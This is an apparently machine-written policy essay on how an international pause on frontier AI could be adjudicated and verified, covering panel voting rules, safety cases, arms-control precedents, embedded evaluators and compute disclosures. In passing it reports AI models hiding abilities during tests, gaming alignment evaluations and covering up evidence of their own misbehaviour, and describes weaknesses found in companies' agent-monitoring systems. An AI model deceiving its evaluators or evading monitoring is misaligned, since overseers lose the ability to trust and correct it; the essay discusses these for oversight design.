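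A waiting period for new models would make the default less contentious. annawang distinguishes waits of a fixed number of days from waits that end when a condition is met. A fixed wait applies to every new frontier model, whether or not anyone has complained about it. The adjudicator could hear a case during that time without first issuing an order, and the model could not help build its successor during the hearing.

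### A worked example with three judges

This example uses only assumed figures. Three judges assess a model independently. Each recognises a real danger 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a harmless model 10% of the time.

If one vote is enough for a finding, the panel misses a danger only when all three judges miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of dangerous cases, so it catches 99.2%. But it raises a false alarm whenever any judge does, which happens in 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of harmless cases. The table gives the same calculation for the other voting rules. Its last two columns assume that a fifth of the models under review are dangerous and that the panel reviews 12 harmless models a year.

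| Votes needed | Dangers caught | False alarms | Chance that a finding is correct | Chance of at least one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 99.2% | 27.1% | 48% | 98% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% | 89% | 29% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% | 99% | 1% |

A panel that acts on any single vote would almost certainly halt the world's frontier training without cause within a year. A panel that requires unanimity would hardly ever do that, but it would miss nearly half of the real dangers. Compared with the single-vote rule, majority rule lowers the detection rate by about ten percentage points and avoids nine-tenths of the false alarms, which seems like a good tradeoff.

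The weight one judge's alarm deserves depends on how common dangerous models are. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a single judge will raise an alarm for 160 of them and for 80 of the 800 harmless ones, so a model that sets off an alarm is dangerous in 160 of 240 cases, or about 67%. If the other two judges have examined the same model and found nothing wrong, the probability falls to 9%. If two of the three judges raise an alarm, it is 78%.

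### When a pause is worth calling

Whether 9% or 78% is enough depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of missing a real danger, less whatever a justified pause would have cost. A pause costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, because it is wasted only if there is no danger. Carrying on costs *p* × *M*. The pause is the better choice when

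*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a needless pause and a missed danger are equally bad, the parties should pause when danger is more likely than not. If a missed danger is nine times as bad, they should pause when the probability of danger is above 10%. The rule assumes that a pause would avert the danger. If it would only halve the harm, *M*, the loss from wrongly failing to pause, has to be smaller and the threshold higher.

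The parties can use the same formula to choose a voting rule. For the three judges in the example, acting on one vote is best only if a missed danger is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, and requiring all three votes is best only if a false alarm is at least 3.6 times as bad as a missed danger. Between those ratios, a majority is best. On these figures, a government that insists on unanimity is acting as if a needless pause were several times worse than a missed catastrophe. Diplomats tend to favor unanimity because it protects every party.

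The formula also shows how two governments can agree about the evidence and still disagree about pausing. Suppose both put the chance of danger at 30%. If one considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm, its threshold is 20% and it wants to pause. If the other considers them equally bad, its threshold is 50% and it wants to continue. More testing might not resolve this disagreement. They would do better to agree on a threshold when they sign, before either knows whose model will reach it first.

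A short pause is less disruptive than a long one, so the parties can accept weaker evidence for it. One judge's alarm might be enough to stop training for two weeks while testers check again, and a majority could then confirm the pause or let it lapse. Similarly, emergency orders in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues expire after 30 days unless the council approves them.

### Why real panels would do worse

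All these figures depend on the judges making their mistakes independently. In practice they would probably read the same test results, most of them supplied by the developer. If the model had concealed an ability during the tests, every judge would miss it. Suppose 15% of real dangers don't show up in the shared evidence. No panel can then catch more than 85%, however many judges it has and however they vote. If all three judges simply follow the same report, they always vote alike, and every voting rule gives the results of a single judge, with 80% of dangers caught and 10% false alarms. Giving the judges different evidence would help. For example, one team could run its own tests while another reads the company's internal records.

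A different problem arises when judges vote out of national loyalty. On a panel of one American judge, one Chinese judge and one from a third country, assessing an American model, the American might always vote against a finding. A majority then needs both of the others, and the panel catches 64% of dangers with a 1% false alarm rate. If the Chinese judge also always votes for a finding, their votes cancel out and the third judge decides alone. The American judge's vote would block every finding if the rule required unanimity, and the Chinese judge's vote would trigger a pause for every American model if one vote were enough.

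A veto can do more damage than a requirement for unanimity among judges, because a government can use it without looking at the evidence. If the developer's government vetoed only half of the majority panel's correct findings, the share of dangers that led to a pause would fall from 89.6% to 44.8%, well below what one honest judge would achieve.

### The argument against pacing by safety case

An agreement could require the developer to show that a model is safe, instead of requiring judges to find that it is dangerous. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. Under pacing by safety case, a company must convince outside auditors before it deploys a model. If they are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

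In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog, Westover (2026) argues that safety-case-based pacing would not slow companies down when it matters, even though it looks like a strict rule. Some of his premises are much stronger than others.

One objection to relying on safety cases is that deploying a dangerous model is only one of the ways an AI company can cause harm. Even if a government had a perfect test of whether deploying a given model would do direct damage, it would be a mistake to rely on that test alone, because thieves could steal the company's algorithms or an undeployed model and use them elsewhere. Auditors could address this by demanding a safety case before training or internal use and requiring it to cover theft. Safety cases can also be combined with other measures. The law that Amodei proposes, as Mowshowitz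 (2026) outlines it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, combines risk assessments with audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. These measures mostly answer the objection, although a wider safety case is also harder to judge.

Westover also thinks the halt would come too late. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Engineers usually add a margin for this, and auditors could do the same by refusing approval well before a model reached the dangerous level. The margin would have to cover both errors in the tests and the time needed to stop. Nobody has good figures for either, so this is only a partial solution.

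Westover adds that rivals will find it hard to believe a company that promises to stop later. A company that slows down now shows that it is serious by making a sacrifice. A halt that comes without warning might also leave governments too little time to negotiate an international one. But governments can negotiate the terms long before anyone knows the date, and some that would never accept a slowdown today might agree to a conditional one. Westover is right that a small real slowdown is better evidence than a promise, but the parties could slow down a little now and also promise to stop later.

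He also worries that companies would avoid risky tests and external deployment so that auditors have nothing to object to, leaving the public less aware of what the models can do. An agreement could prevent much of this by making the tests compulsory and counting a missing test as a failed one.

The most serious premise is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Others agree with much of this. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for, then argue that it is acceptably safe under defined conditions and, usually, for its intended use. A general-purpose model has no such narrow conditions, and many of the worst fears concern things nobody intended. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*,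 writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the model to game them. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor.

A defender of safety cases can reply that if nobody can make a convincing case, the auditors should reject every case and development should stop, so weak science makes the rule stricter. Westover expects the opposite. He thinks the pressure to continue will be so great that auditors will accept weak arguments, and companies will carry on as dangerously as before, but with the auditors' approval. More auditors would not help much if the same pressure pushed all of them towards approval. His prediction is about how people behave, so logic alone can't refute it, and the little experience there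 is supports it. When Apollo advised against deploying an early Claude Opus 4, Anthropic decided for itself when it had met the objection. The defender's reply works only if the auditors are independent and a rejection automatically halts development.

Safety cases are complicated, and Westover fears that auditors without a clear standard will favour some companies over others. Using the same auditors for every developer, publishing their reasons and allowing appeals would reduce this risk, and the rulings might eventually form a standard, as happens in case law. This is easier within one country. If an American company lost a close decision to a Chinese one, both the company and its government would have trouble telling bias from honest disagreement.

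Finally, he warns that the halt might last too long, which would delay the benefits of AI and could let an adversary get ahead. This is in tension with the prediction that auditors will approve dangerous models, though a confused process could approve some dangerous models and hold others back too long. The concern about adversaries is also much weaker in a multilateral pause, because the adversary would have stopped too.

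Westover would rather start with fixed limits. He suggests banning AI research from using models less than six months old, or any model made after January 2026. He also suggests cutting the computing power used for AI research to zero, or to 10% of its level at the end of 2026. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and security failures at AI companies are enough evidence to act now. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a science of risk assessment and governments would try to agree on an international ban. If they failed to agree, he would have the United States sabotage Chinese AI development to gain time for safety work, though sabotage would be hard to combine with any later agreement.

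Fixed limits avoid the problem of error rates because nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous, which is a strong reason to prefer them as a first step. But they don't permanently remove the need for an adjudicator. Westover himself wants governments to adjust the pace of AI progress by holistic judgement, based partly on how risky particular models are, and people will dispute those judgements too.

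### What the older agreements provide

States have dealt with disputed arms control findings for decades. In each of the agreements below, the dispute is about whether a state has broken a promise, whereas a company could meet an AI trigger without having done anything wrong.

| Procedure | Who decides | Vote | Time limit | If there is no decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal: broken commitments | The complaining state, then the Security Council | A resolution to keep sanctions relief, open to veto | 35 days of talks, then 30 days | Sanctions return |
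| Iran deal: access to suspect sites | The Joint Commission | Five of eight members | 24 days in all | A member can file a complaint |
| Nuclear safeguards | The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A majority of those voting | None fixed | No finding |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | The Executive Council, which can only block | Three quarters of all members | 12 hours | The inspection goes ahead |

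#### The Iran nuclear deal

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It formed a Joint Commission with the deal's other participants, which were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* includes the text of the deal as an annex. A participant that believed another was breaking the deal could complain to the Commission, which had 15 days to resolve the matter. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days. Either side could also ask for a non-binding opinion from a board of three members, one appointed by each side and one independent. After five more days in the Commission, a complainant that was still dissatisfied and considered the breach significant could notify the Security Council.

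The Council would then vote on a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions. If the resolution did not pass within 30 days, the old sanctions would return. A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect a state from sanctions, but under this rule vetoing the resolution would guarantee their return. If no member proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to propose it.

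A pause agreement could copy this reversal. After a party had complained and talks had failed, a pause would begin unless the council voted to let training continue, so no government could use a veto to protect its own company. The drawback is that nobody really judges whether the complaint is correct, because the procedure depends on what the complaining state believes. The other participants in the Iran deal could accept that because the sanctions fell on Iran. A pause would stop everyone, and a country whose companies were behind might willingly stop its own training to stop its rivals'. Iran also declared in the text that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal, and a remedy that ends the agreement is of little use when the aim is to keep everyone stopped.

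The deadlines were weaker than they looked because the participants could extend them by consensus. France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process on 14 January 2020. According to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*, the participants extended the talks nine days later and made the extension indefinite on 4 February. The sanctions returned only in 2025, when the Security Council reimposed six earlier resolutions, as the UK government (2025) and its allies told the IAEA's board that November. Frontier developers would go through several generations of models during a delay that long. Even the full 65 days would be long for AI, though a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of those days.

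The deal had a quicker procedure for disputes over access. If Iran and inspectors could not agree within 14 days about a suspect site, the Commission had seven days to advise on a solution by a vote of five of its eight members, and Iran had three more days to carry it out. The three European countries, the European Union and the United States had five votes between them, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran accepted this under heavy sanctions. Neither the United States nor China is likely to join a commission in which the other side has a built-in majority. The UN Security Council also said that the deal should not set a precedent for any other state.

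#### The IAEA's board

The IAEA separates the people who establish the facts from those who judge them. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board of Governors for a formal finding. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from any outside source, while the board's members represent governments. Each member has one vote, and a finding needs only a majority of those voting. The board must report non-compliance to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. By 2022 there had been six such cases, according to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna.

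In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, after the agency had spent years investigating traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The IAEA (2026) later restated the finding, saying that Iran's many failures to cooperate fully and promptly were themselves non-compliance. The board therefore did not have to prove that Iran was building a bomb. A pause agreement should copy this by letting the adjudicator treat the trigger as met if a developer fails to hand over test results or internal records by a set date, so that developers would no longer benefit from hiding evidence.

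The board took another 15 months to refer the finding to the Security Council. It did so on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against (The Express Tribune, 2026). At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a developer would make 30 months' worth of progress in those 15 months.

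The board overruled two great powers by majority vote, but both have a veto in the Security Council, where the case went next. Iran rejected the legal basis of the referral. It had still not let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, including its three enrichment plants, according to Al-Monitor (2026). A finding by majority vote is easier to reach than one by consensus, but a state that rejects it can still refuse to admit inspectors.

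The analogy with AI is weakest on evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Two laboratories that analyse the same uranium should get the same result. No comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI model before it happens, and experts would not all accept the findings of current techniques for looking inside a model. Most governments on a board of 35 countries would also have no frontier developer to stop. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly.

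#### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, any member state can demand an inspection of any site in another. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if, within 12 hours, at least three-quarters of all its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected may vote. The host may get as little as 12 hours' notice. Afterwards the inspectors report what they found and how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask. A state that abused this right may have to help pay for the inspection.

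This default suits gathering evidence better than ordering a pause. A needless inspection wastes a few days, so by the formula above, even a small chance of finding something justifies it. Any party to a pause agreement could have the right to demand that independent testers examine a named model, and the tests would go ahead unless a large majority objected. Pausing needlessly does far more harm, so a single complaint should not be enough to start a long pause.

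Three features of the Chemical Weapons Convention would not carry over well to AI. It bars the disputing states from the vote, which works in a large council but would leave nobody to vote in a council made up of the United States and China. It also lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but an AI company's model weights and training methods are both among its most valuable secrets and part of the evidence. Finally, governments have accused each other of violations without requesting an inspection of the sites, presumably because a formal request is a hostile act. Testing every frontier model on a schedule would remove the need for such requests.

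Scher and colleagues list challenge inspections as one way to find undeclared AI chips. The precedent fits that use more closely because inspectors can count chips.

### Making a trigger checkable

An agreement between the United States and China would have to work without much trust in either side's judgement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify together. They examine how to turn broad goals for governing AI into "concrete, checkable claims", and discuss three complementary ways of checking them, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

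Past cooperation is an imperfect guide to triggers, because the paper is mainly about giving each country confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. A country can keep every commitment while one of its companies builds a model that meets a trigger. Still, turning goals into checkable claims would help with triggers too. Take a trigger for autonomous hacking. The finding could rest on four claims:

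1. The weights that the testers received belong to the developer's most capable model.
2. The testers ran the agreed tests on those weights, with the agreed amount of computing.
3. The model succeeded in a stated share of the tests.
4. That share is above the limit in the agreement.

Experts from a rival country could check each of these, perhaps by watching the tests, comparing a hash of the weights, or reading records made by the chips themselves. They could not check in the same way whether the tests measure the danger the parties had in mind, so the parties would have to settle that when they chose the tests. The adjudicator would then have far less to argue about, but the agreement would miss any danger nobody had written a test for. An agreement could cover that gap by separately allowing a short provisional pause, decided by majority vote on whatever evidence there was.

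## When inspectors inside the companies can replace detection from outside

Experts from a rival country can confirm that testers received a developer's most capable model only if somebody has seen what else the developer is building. A promise to stop training raises the same problem. Governments could rely on outside detection, which means finding prohibited training without the developer's help, for example by tracking chips, power use or data centres. Or they could send people inside. The case for sending people inside runs as follows:

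1. Outside detection exists to find what a developer hides.
2. A developer that opens its models, records and computing systems to inspectors hides less.
3. Inspectors with that access can check a stop using tools the company already runs.
4. So a pause does not have to wait for new detection technology.

The fullest version of this argument appears in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary published eight days after the employees' statement on pacing. It argues that inspectors who can read the work itself don't need chips to prove what they are running. It is responding to people who think a slowdown including China would first need years of research. They think neither country would accept monitoring that exposed its trade secrets, so chips would have to prove what they were running without revealing the work. A government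 determined to cheat could probably defeat today's methods for doing this, for instance by extracting a chip's secret keys or flipping its bits with a laser.

### Whole-lab inspection

The commentary calls its proposal whole-lab inspection. It would work roughly like this:

1. The United States and China admit inspectors from both countries to their frontier AI companies and data centres.
2. Each company gives the inspectors read-only access to staff messages, work logs, code and records of what its chips are doing. They can see about as much as the company's head of security but can't change anything.
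3. The inspectors look for possible violations, starting with the jobs that use the most computing. AI agents, either the company's own or trusted outside ones, help them search the records.
4. Inspectors on site question employees about their work and examine the hardware.
5. Auditors compare the chips that the companies have declared with the production and sales records of the leading chip makers. They also check satellite images and electricity use.

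Companies would have to build little to allow these inspections, according to AI Frontiers, because most already record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data, and they save logs of experiments to track computing use. Besides enforcing a halt to large training runs, inspectors could limit how long AI agents work unsupervised or stop agents from starting training runs themselves. They could also restrict post-training, the later rounds in which a model practises particular skills, to approved fields such as safety or medicine.

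These finer limits would be much harder to check than a full stop. Training a model to write formally verified code, one of the examples of permitted training, might well make it better at AI research too. An inspector can see from job records that post-training is happening, but needs to understand the data and results to judge whether it is allowed.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

No company has admitted foreign inspectors on these terms. The closest existing arrangement is at Anthropic, which has embedded evaluators from an American non-profit. When Amodei committed the company to this in September, he tasked them with checking that Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the alignment of both its training processes and its finished models.

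Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The most detailed account of the terms is a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Six METR employees have company computers, a place to work, and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. It withholds a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with other companies, and because it considers that a leak would be damaging while the information rarely matters for judging risk. When the architecture does matter, staff can share it with explicit approval.

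Anthropic has set up three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest level, evaluators see only what a narrow study requires and need the company's approval to publish. At the middle level, they see more and can publish without approval. The highest level, which only METR has reached, adds employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories defined beforehand. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. METR may tell the public how much access it actually received.

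Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company shows some safety information to outside evaluators instead of publishing it. The information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the evaluators examine it and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than anyone outside, and a resident examiner can notice a danger to the public before it does harm. The comparison fairly describes what the evaluators see, but Karpf's objection still applies: the law doesn't back them as it backs bank examiners.

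Other evaluators have narrower roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. For a trial review of an earlier report, it reportedly received the unredacted text and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company is expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. It also says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

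On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Altman had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of that promise.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Evaluators with good access to a company's people and models may still not know what most of its chips are doing. A verified compute allocation disclosure is a company's report of how it uses its computing power, checked by an independent auditor. Larsen and Dean describe the process in four steps.

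The company logs every job run on its chips in a database, with the job's size in GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). Each entry records who ran the job, on what type of chip and when. For research jobs, the entry also identifies the code and data used, any further jobs the job started, and any AI agent that launched it. For customer use, the entry records the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trains on the result. It includes the conversation only if the customer's contract allows the company to keep it.

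The company converts hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI models then sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that makes models more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. They admit that they have no precise definition and that many cases are borderline.

The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a list of discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects that aren't capabilities research, chosen at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to the computing it used.

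**Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The table gives the example shares. The second column illustrates slower development, and its capabilities share is still above the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose.

| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer use that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
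| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The random sample would catch large-scale mislabelling fairly quickly. If 5% of the computing labelled as other research went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 projects would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. Over two reports, the chance would rise to 95%. If the mislabelled share were only 1%, one sample would have a 26% chance of including a mislabelled project. These figures assume that somebody recognises a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes.

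Larsen and Dean don't think this basic version could verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has tested that claim, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail. If the 6% is a share of all the developer's computing, a developer that reported 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That might be tolerable in a slowdown, but in a full stop, a developer with a million chips could have 60,000 of them training a new model, which is enough for some large runs.

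Some disclosures could be wrong without anyone lying. A company that faces a cap has an incentive to describe a borderline project as safety research, or to pay outside services to do part of its research. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives. Larsen and Dean would therefore attach legal liability to the disclosures, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial statements. A chief executive who faces that liability will probably want to check the figures before signing.

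### Evidence of danger and evidence of a stop

Testers with access only to the model can learn a great deal about whether it meets a capability trigger by running it for weeks, reading its reasoning and trying to draw out abilities it doesn't show at first. But they learn almost nothing about whether the company has stopped training, because it could be training a more capable model elsewhere without changing the one they are testing.

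Access to the model alone isn't quite enough even to judge whether the trigger has been met. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, has pointed out that an AI agent combines a model with other software, and that better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testers who lack the company's best software may therefore underestimate the danger. They also have to take the company's word that no stronger model exists. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI therefore gave METR non-public information along with their best internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. The information covered how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and trends in the pace of progress.

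| Form of access | Evidence that a trigger has been met | Evidence that training has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | Strong for that model's abilities | Almost none |
| Embedded evaluators | Strong, since they see tests, internal data and staff | Moderate for one company, if they can see every job and have enough people |
| Whole-lab inspection | Potentially strong, if the inspectors include expert testers | Strong at the sites they can enter |
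| Verified compute allocation disclosures | Weak for most dangers | Good for large jobs, within the margin of error |

The disclosures could help with one kind of trigger, AI self-improvement. Because the log would record which AI agent started each research job, an auditor could work out how much of a company's research its models were starting. That would be better evidence of self-improvement than the share of code that AI writes, although it wouldn't show whether the research was good.

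Inside access has already changed what outsiders know about a threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its risk report. Its central estimate there was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

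If that threshold had been the trigger for a pause, a government with only the public report would have seen no case to discuss. But METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerned. Evaluators in a pause agreement would need the right to report to the adjudicator at once, before publishing.

The adjudicator would also need to see non-public evidence, such as what Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company's acceleration. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. This helps keep the evaluator honest, but it doesn't let anyone else check the conclusion. An agreement could let evaluators show the unredacted evidence to the adjudicator confidentially, which would address Anthropic's stated concern about helping other developers as long as nobody who saw it worked for one.

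METR's 11-week assessment occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work on a single question at one company. Confirming a stop would take more labour, because inspectors would have to watch every large job at every company for as long as the pause lasted. Six evaluators might notice a new frontier training run at Anthropic, but they could hardly review all its smaller experiments.

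### How well the premises hold

Outside detection exists largely to find what developers hide, but it also shows whether inspectors are looking in all the right places. Lifland says auditors must verify both that the computing they can see follows the allocation the company claims and that there is no other computing. Access helps enormously with the first task but can't complete the second, because inspectors can't visit a data centre they don't know about. AI Frontiers accepts this, so its plan includes chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use.

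The plan therefore needs outside detection, but it has the substantial advantage of not needing new detection technology. If outside detection only has to establish whether large groups of chips are missing from the list, old methods may be good enough to start with, though they could never show what kind of research a known data centre was running.

The premise that an open developer hides less has the best support. The evaluators found doubts in the private risk report that were missing from the public one. But once employees know that inspectors from a rival state are reading their messages, anyone who wants to break the rules will arrange it in person. Inspectors would learn most from records that a company needs for its own work, such as the list of jobs waiting for chips. A large secret run would be hard to manage without such records, though a small experiment might not need them.

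The weakest premise is that inspectors can rely on tools the company already runs. Companies built those tools to catch outside attackers, careless employees and misbehaving AI agents, and assumed that management was honest. But managers control the systems an inspector would read, so if they falsified a log, an inspector with read-only access would see only the falsified version.

The tools have had gaps even against the threats they were built for. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. A similar three-week test at OpenAI in October, with a researcher from Redwood Research, also found several. METR has warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and says companies should treat their monitoring tools as critical to security.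 This is a problem for AI Frontiers' suggestion that inspectors could use a company's own AI agents to search its records, because the company trained those agents and they might have been involved in whatever the inspectors were looking for.

Inspectors could depend less on the logs if they walked through a data centre and compared the racks with the inventory, put their own meters on the power lines, or chose a job at random and had it repeated in front of them. These checks need no new technology, but they take more people and time, and are more intrusive, than giving inspectors a password.

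How much the weakness matters also depends on what the agreement prohibits. Under the simplest kind of stop, companies may only run existing models for customers, so any training job in the records is a violation. Under a 15% cap, inspectors have to trust the records and then agree on what thousands of jobs were for. Whole-lab inspection looks like a convincing way to begin a strict stop soon between governments that both want it. The suggestion in AI Frontiers that this kind of joint verification could be enough for many years of delay seems too optimistic. The parties would have years to learn how the inspectors work, and the audits that Brundage and colleagues describe cannot yet rule out serious deception.

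### Stolen secrets and spies

An inspector with enough access to catch a violation at an AI company also has enough access to steal its technology. Reading the code and training data may teach the inspector exactly how to build the model, whereas a foreign officer who counts missiles for an arms control agreement learns little about how to build one.

AI Frontiers replies that the secrets are already leaking. Employees move between companies, publish their research and share breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign government can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks or smuggle spyware in with the hardware. If a country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up using stolen methods, so the leading country would lose little by admitting inspectors.

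This argument has some merit, but the companies evidently don't believe that their secrets are already lost. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from six METR employees who work under an enforceable contract, and it would surely object much more to showing it to Chinese government officials. Legal access is also more useful than theft, because an inspector can ask the engineer who wrote the code what it does, while a hacker gets only what is on the machine.

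The leak would also make the agreement more fragile. If one side left after a year of inspections, it would keep what it had learned of the other side's best methods. That knowledge would shorten its breakout time, the time it needs to reach a dangerous capability after leaving. The country that was behind would gain most, so the leading country has a reason to refuse inspections.

Several measures would limit who sees sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive information only to some members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Or an AI model could read material that is too sensitive to share and summarize it for the auditors, though they would then have to trust the model. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic's contract separates the six evaluators from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with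 Anthropic on other projects. Such contracts work when a court can punish a breach, but a government would not expect a foreign court to punish that country's own intelligence officers.

The rules of the pause could do more to protect company secrets, since a stricter pause would expose fewer of them. Inspectors who check a full stop mainly need to know that no training job is running, which reveals little about how the company trains its models. If the agreement allows some research and forbids the rest, they have to read code and examine data to tell the two apart. Testing for a trigger is also a smaller task than watching a whole company, so the parties could give it to a few people whom both sides accept and let a larger group of foreign inspectors see only the computing records.

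Evaluators give thieves another target. METR holds confidential information from several competing developers, so one break-in could expose all of it. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, according to a METR (2026) security update. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. Inspectors with read-only access to every frontier company in two countries would attract attackers who are far more capable.

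Sabotage through the network is a smaller danger because inspectors with read-only access cannot change a model or delete a file. But whole-lab inspection also gives them physical access to the hardware, and a device planted in a server room could do both. Host governments would presumably insist on escorts and searches, as they do at military sites, which would give a host that wanted to hide something another way to slow the inspectors down.

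### Dependence on the company's goodwill

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Besides the objection Karpf cites, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

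METR's finances give it some independence from Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, only free use of the models. By August it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need Anthropic's cooperation to stay funded, though it still depends on Anthropic for access.

METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. In a review on 20 October, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It doubted that the methods in the company's report would have reliably detected a high risk. After seeing private examples of past misbehaviour, it also judged the monitoring to be weaker than the public information suggested. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic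 still had the right to veto that review under older terms and didn't use it. This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic and that Anthropic will tolerate criticism, but it doesn't show what either would do if METR's conclusion stopped a training run worth billions of dollars.

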